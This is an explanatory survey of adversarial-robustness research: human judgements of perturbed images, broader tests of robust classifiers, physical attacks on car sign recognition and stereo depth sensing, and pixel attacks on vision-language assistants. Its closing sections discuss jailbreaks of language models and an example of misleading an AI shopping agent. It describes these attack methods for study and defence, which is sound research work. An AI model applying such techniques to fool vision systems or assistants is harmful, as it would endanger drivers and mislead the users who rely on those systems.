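The estimate is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. Those errors, not the attack, account for three or four of the ten points that people lose. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against one designed to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how often attacks create invalid images on other benchmarks, so nobody yet knows how many of AdvXL's errors on ImageNet involve such images.

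The evidence of the same effect is weaker for the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere". *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that chose the attacker's label for two images perturbed at 8/255. The audience had only a short list of classes to choose from, and one of the defence's designers wrote the account.

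### Changes that a model should not ignore

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when what the picture shows has changed, as with the altered MNIST digits. Tramèr and colleagues call an image that exploits this an invariance-based adversarial example. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model that is too stable still answers 3.

Their automatic search altered the digit that people saw in 55 of 100 images by changing a few pixels, typically about 25. On those 55 images, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time. ABS, the model that recognises digits by drawing them, agreed 58% of the time, and its black-and-white version 47%. Their ℓ∞ changes had produced the same pattern.

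Ordinary test sets rarely reveal the problem, because a model can score well using patterns that are too stable. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although people don't recognise an 8 this way.

Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm is too faint to notice. A network that kept its answer under every change of that size would call the pineapple a goldfinch, so a budget of 19 is too large for this picture. The same budget also excludes some harmless changes, because sliding a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a larger ℓ2 norm, and nobody would relabel the bird.

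A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images correctly. If a measure always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, a classifier could label every image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Nobody can paint a pineapple by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, the standard ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet. Larger budgets may allow changes that alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, they cite changes of 25/255 that reliably fooled people, yet some defences aim to resist changes of up to 32/255.

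### Images on which robust models disagree

Tests with altered images depend on knowing whether the right answer has changed. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this by searching for images that two models confidently label differently. In its simplest form, the score to maximise is

score(x) = min[ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) ]

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to class a, and p_B(b | x) is the probability that model B gives to a different class b. If A is 95% sure that an image is a 7 and B is 90% sure that it is a 3, the score is 0.9. Whatever people see in the image, their answer counts against at least one of the models.

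Golan and colleagues made such images for pairs of models drawn from nine MNIST models and had 30 people rate them. ABS predicted the ratings best. When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, people usually found the images meaningless. On CIFAR-10, the model that best predicted people's ratings was again one that learns what images look like as well as how to label them.

Reznik and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet in November 2026, using four adversarially trained networks. To get images that people could classify, they searched over the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of over pixels. For each pair of networks, they chose two target classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and looked for an image that one network would classify as a lion and the other as a race car. Their search algorithm used only the networks' outputs, so gradient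 masking could not interfere. They ran it at least eight times for each combination of networks and classes and kept the three images that most divided the networks, for a total of 1,008.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images by choosing between the two target classes, with no time limit. Ten people saw each image. The table shows how often each network's choice matched an individual person's on the images designed to make that network disagree with another.

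| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed.

These figures make the networks look worse than they are because the researchers chose images on which the two networks in a pair gave opposite answers. People had to choose between those two answers, so every response agreed with exactly one network. The four figures therefore had to average 50%, even if all four networks matched people on almost every other image.

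The design did not force all four networks to score near 50%, though. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation between individuals. That network then scored 85% to 88% on the images aimed at it. In the real data, no network came close to that score, and no pair had a clear winner. So none of the four had category boundaries like people's.

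Results for networks that the search had not targeted measure the mismatch better. The original four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with other pairs. Another 17 robust networks from RobustBench averaged 67.3% on all 1,008 images, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the average for the 17 networks was a little over halfway from chance to the agreement between people. The networks may agree with people more often on ordinary photographs, because these images were chosen to make similar networks disagree.

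Across the 17 networks, which did not include AdvXL, higher robust accuracy was not associated with better agreement, although a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation. The results do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy, which covers only small changes to real photographs. The generated images fall outside that range, where adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance.

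### Are robust networks closer to human vision?

Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training helps. Other experiments suggest it does. Perturbations generated using Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks changed what people saw, while those from their ordinary network did not. Gaziv and colleagues also cite recordings from monkeys in which single sites in the visual system were about as sensitive to small perturbations as units in robust networks. These recordings support the similarity between brains and robust networks, but weaken the idea that brains are robust at every stage.

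In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded an artificial network's internal response to a photograph, then adjusted random noise until the noise produced nearly the same response. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the original object in the resulting image.

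Images matched at the late layers of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, and people sorted them into 16 categories with near-chance accuracy. Adversarial training made the images easier to recognise in every version tested, though never as easy as real photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect.

However, more robust networks did not reliably match human vision more closely. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the images. They also compared two networks that were equally robust for reasons other than adversarial training, and people recognised one network's images much more easily. Some part of adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to human vision, but a better score on RobustBench is poor evidence of a closer match.

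Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as the best models did in Golan and colleagues' experiments. They cite a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors much like people's and came close to human accuracy on unusual images. Nobody has tested whether such classifiers would draw the boundaries between ImageNet classes where people do.

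## Does resisting small pixel changes protect systems in use?

AdvXL's robust accuracy of 71% was measured against an attacker who receives a random photograph and may change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. Few people with a reason to fool an image recogniser would keep to these limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep to them, and found no compelling example.

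### What attackers need

They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to a bystander | Getting past guards and a camera that looks for banned faces |
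| Any input that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the attack to succeed and will accept a worse image. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, so there is no original picture against which to measure pixel changes.

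Papers on defences often cite a stop sign that someone has altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign recogniser is worth having if it resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

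They acknowledge that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone notices. Both advantages would matter to a seller who wants an AI shopping agent to misread a page without putting off human customers. But even that seller can choose the starting picture, while the standard test does not let the attacker do so.

The usual reply is that any secure model must first resist small changes. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this resistance a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for robustness. An attacker with more options can still make a small change, so a model's accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than its accuracy against small changes alone. Carlini adds in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the worst case matters even without an attacker, because a failure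 that someone can't cause deliberately is unlikely to happen by chance.

This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that training a model to resist small pixel changes helps against anything else. Researchers have used wider tests to try to measure whether it does.

### Bird or bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, not just one with small pixel changes. Models would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", and attackers would have the models' code and parameters. A model would be eliminated if it confidently answered "bicycle" when every human judge agreed that the picture showed a bird. It could abstain on difficult pictures, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean ones correctly. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

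These rules fix two faults of the standard test. A single failure counts, as it would for a real attacker, and human judges decide the correct label, so nobody has to assume that a perturbation preserved it. Using only two very different classes also avoids the disputes over similar dog breeds that complicate ImageNet.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed sets of attacks: ℓ∞ perturbations found without gradients, shifts and rotations, and images from the Boundary Attack. An ImageNet network without adversarial training scored 92.2% on the shifts and rotations, 1.6% on the ℓ∞ perturbations and 4.0% on the Boundary Attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three. (The scores cover the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident.)

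A network trained to resist small pixel changes can still fail on other changes. In a parallel warm-up with two classes of MNIST digits, a small network trained with PGD scored 0% on shifts and rotations, the same as an undefended one.

The main contest seems never to have started. On the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers write that they are checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the launch. That notice dates from April 2020, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. When the index last checked, in October 2024, nobody had updated the code since September 2020. Qin and Uesato's perfect score was therefore against attacks chosen in advance, and Brown and colleagues had expected some uninteresting defences to beat those attacks. It is still unknown whether any model can withstand the main contest.

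### Attacks that a network has not trained against

A second wider test did produce scores for many models. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, using eight kinds of attack. They took the networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations and measured how well they resisted six other kinds of attack, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 means a network resists an attack as well as the best network trained against that attack.

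A network with ordinary training averaged 14.0 on the six attacks. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 raised this to 42.3, so some of the robustness carried over to other attacks. Increasing the training perturbations to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average on the other six to 37.5, and at 32/255 that average fell to 31.8. Beyond a modest perturbation size, the networks were specialising in the attack used in training. Training against ℓ2 perturbations did better, with a best average of 50.7.

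In a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues extended the test to all 1,000 classes and revised the set of attacks. Each attack adds an effect A to the picture x, and PGD searches for the most harmful settings δ:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The budget limits the settings, not the pixels. For snow, δ controls the brightness of each flake, and for warping, how far each part of the picture moves. The team ran a study with people to check that the pictures kept their meaning. The last column of the table shows a network's average accuracy over eight such attacks.

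| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained at ℓ2 budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-B, trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

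Adversarial training clearly helps when the network design is held fixed, as in the three ResNet-50 rows. But DINOv2 had the highest average without adversarial training, probably because it is larger and learned from far more pictures. The two leading models, DINOv2 and the robust ViT-B, resist different attacks. When the attack altered the picture in JPEG's compressed form, the ViT-B scored 52.6% and DINOv2 scored 14.3%. When it laid coloured polygons over the picture, the ViT-B scored 8.1% and DINOv2 scored 46.2%.

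Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a network can resist unforeseen attacks without resisting small pixel changes. This is true when results are averaged over separate attacks, but it would not help a defender whose attacker can choose the method, because small ℓ∞ changes alone defeat ConvNeXt-V2-L on every picture. The test therefore doesn't refute the argument that resisting small changes is necessary. The results count much more strongly against the idea that it might be nearly enough, since the robust ViT-B lost more than half of its remaining accuracy when the attack changed. The tests predate AdvXL, so they don't show how much its scale would help.

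Some of the gap may be fairly easy to close. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.4% against unforeseen attacks and from 84.3% to 87.1% on clean images.

### Printed pictures, a turtle and road signs

An attack on a physical object has to work through a camera, at distances and angles the attacker doesn't control. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier, which still misclassified many of them. Photographing the prints disrupted the perturbations from a one-step attack less than the finer ones from a multi-step attack.

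Anish Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. They found its surface pattern by searching for one that fooled a network on average over random viewpoints and lighting. Athalye later used the same averaging technique against randomised defences. Other researchers used stickers and printed posters to make recognisers miss or misread road signs.

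Most of these experiments used models that researchers had trained themselves or downloaded, but early evidence suggested that products were vulnerable too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, made without access to the target system, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition on real drives.

A broader test had less alarming results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold in the United States. They first rebuilt three published attacks and repeated the original tests, with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the attacks' low success rate on the cars. Of 30 combinations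 of car, sign, attack and the model used to design the attack, 28 had no effect on the car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks moved from one model to another.

Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. A car can therefore be vulnerable even when the average success rate across products is low.

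Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the difference. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign and its position until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments, and the attack works 95% of the time at each, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

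0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has the opposite advantage, because one success is enough. If a fake sign works only 5% of the time at each moment, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, detections from one moment to the next are not independent, but Wang and colleagues prove that hiding a sign is never easier than faking one under this design. They also rescored earlier attacks that had full access to the model, and some with success rates of about 50% to 90% by the old measures fell to 6.6% or less.

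The system around the recogniser may therefore have helped make the cars hard to attack. The experiment does not show that the recognisers would resist small perturbations, or even the same stickers in a single frame. The tests also covered only hidden signs, the case in which memory helps the defender.

### Depth perception and a patterned car

Two cases from 2026 involve large, visible patterns that no small-norm budget describes. In the first, Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities studied systems that judge distance with a pair of cameras. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the system converts this shift into a distance:

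distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.12 metres apart, a shift of 20 pixels between the two images means the object is 6 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match one stripe with its neighbour, measure a shift of 25 pixels and place the object at 4.8 metres.

According to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

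The announcement is evidence that the failure exists, but it gives no success rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often the failure would happen in traffic. The case is still useful for comparing defences, because the ambiguity arises when the system matches the two pictures, and making an object classifier robust would not remove it. Rampazzi's group changed how the systems handle repeated patterns rather than relying on training with more examples of them.

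The second case is weaker evidence. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, covered a Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognising the car, which still appears in the footage. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, but the article includes no count of passes, no comparison with an unpatterned car and no response from Flock.

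Swearingen's method is more convincing than that single drive. A program paints a pattern, checks whether detection software still finds the object, and changes the pattern if it does. Swearingen reports running about 31 million tests and finding patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors in the collection. The traffic-sign study is a good reason not to assume, without measurements, that this success on open software carries over to a product.

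### Models that read images and text

Many new products use a model that takes both pictures and text and answers in sentences. An attacker can aim for any false description, not just one of 999 wrong labels. The image encoder, which processes the picture, is often a version of CLIP. Attackers can use gradients against it as they can against any other image network, so an obvious defence is to replace it with a robust encoder.

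Malik and colleagues did this with LLaVA, training it in the usual way with different encoders. They attacked each version with full access to the model, using 500 pictures from each of several datasets. The table shows average scores on two captioning datasets, measured by CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones. FARE is an earlier robust version of CLIP. The last column is for a stronger attack that uses several reference captions and tries again on pictures where earlier attempts failed.

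| Image encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL, largest network | 85.7 | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 |
| AdvXL ViT-L, without ImageNet stage | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXL ViT-H, without ImageNet stage | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

The best encoders were adversarially trained on captioned web pictures, without AdvXL's final stage of training on ImageNet labels. That stage seems to remove abilities that classification doesn't require. On questions about text in a picture, accuracy without an attack was 42.9% with CLIP, 42.3% with the ViT-H in the last row and 22.6% with the largest AdvXL network.

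Across four question-answering datasets, the largest AdvXL network averaged 45.8% without an attack, 35.2% at 4/255 and 27.6% at 8/255. The stronger attack reduced its average to 22.4%, and reduced the version with CLIP from 54.6% to zero. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore carries over from classification to a much more open task. But it fades quickly as the allowed change grows, since even the best encoder lost more than half of its caption score under the stronger attack.

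Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the rest of LLaVA. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, caption scores on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the stronger attack dropped to zero. But with the robust ViT-L encoder, the training raised question-answering accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. The language part apparently cannot learn to compensate for an encoder whose output an attacker controls.

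Adding random noise to each incoming picture seemed to be a defence that needed much less computation. It brought the ordinary CLIP version close to the robust ones, even when the attack averaged over the noise. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against an attacker who adapts fully to it, so they recommend it only where attackers don't know how the system processes the picture. That caution is sensible because earlier defences based on noise fared badly.

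A more capable model is not necessarily more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD. Llama answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations.

In 2026, Nie and colleagues used transfer attacks to show that commercial models are also vulnerable, even to attackers who cannot see inside them. Small perturbations may matter more for these products than Gilmer and colleagues could have expected in 2018, because a picture that looks normal to its owner can now change what an assistant reports or does.

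### Harder problems than pixels

In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Rando and colleagues call the small-perturbation problem "largely unsolved" and say they think the problems that have replaced it are worse. A common one is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its training.

An attack on an image classifier can have a precise goal, such as making the label wrong without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. For jailbreaks, nobody has a formal definition of "harmful", and the attacker may write anything. Finding a successful attack is also harder, because text comes in separate units that an attacker can't adjust slightly in the direction of a gradient. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge can be mistaken or fooled. Companies also update their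 models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

They worry that researchers who struggled to test defences under the simple rules will do worse under vague ones. Carlini's talk describes an example from a leading security conference. A defence had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its designers' attack raised accuracy to 100% on the images tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was moving in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

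Calling the problem "largely unsolved" is fair if solving it means that an attacker gains nothing, but the description leaves out considerable progress. AdvXL's robust accuracy on ImageNet is more than twice that of an early adversarially trained network under the same limit on pixel changes. One of the paper's arguments about language models is also dated. It cites 2024 work in which people found better attacks than automated methods did, but AI agents have since improved on existing attack methods, as in the *Claudini* experiments. Better automatic attacks would make defences easier to test but would also help attackers.

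One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real security. They agree that studying real attacks is valuable, but recommend smaller, well-defined problems for measuring scientific progress. They also consider the objection that newer language models are harder to attack, and reply that this may be progress against typical attacks, with little improvement in the worst case.

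A more serious challenge is that a product may not need a model that withstands every attack, because its makers can add filters, monitoring and other layers until attacks rarely succeed. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but object that the layers also make a system harder for outsiders to test, so its owners may mistake obscurity for security. Commercial cars offer some support for both sides. Their memory of detected signs makes real signs harder to hide but fake ones easier to plant, and an outside team reported this.
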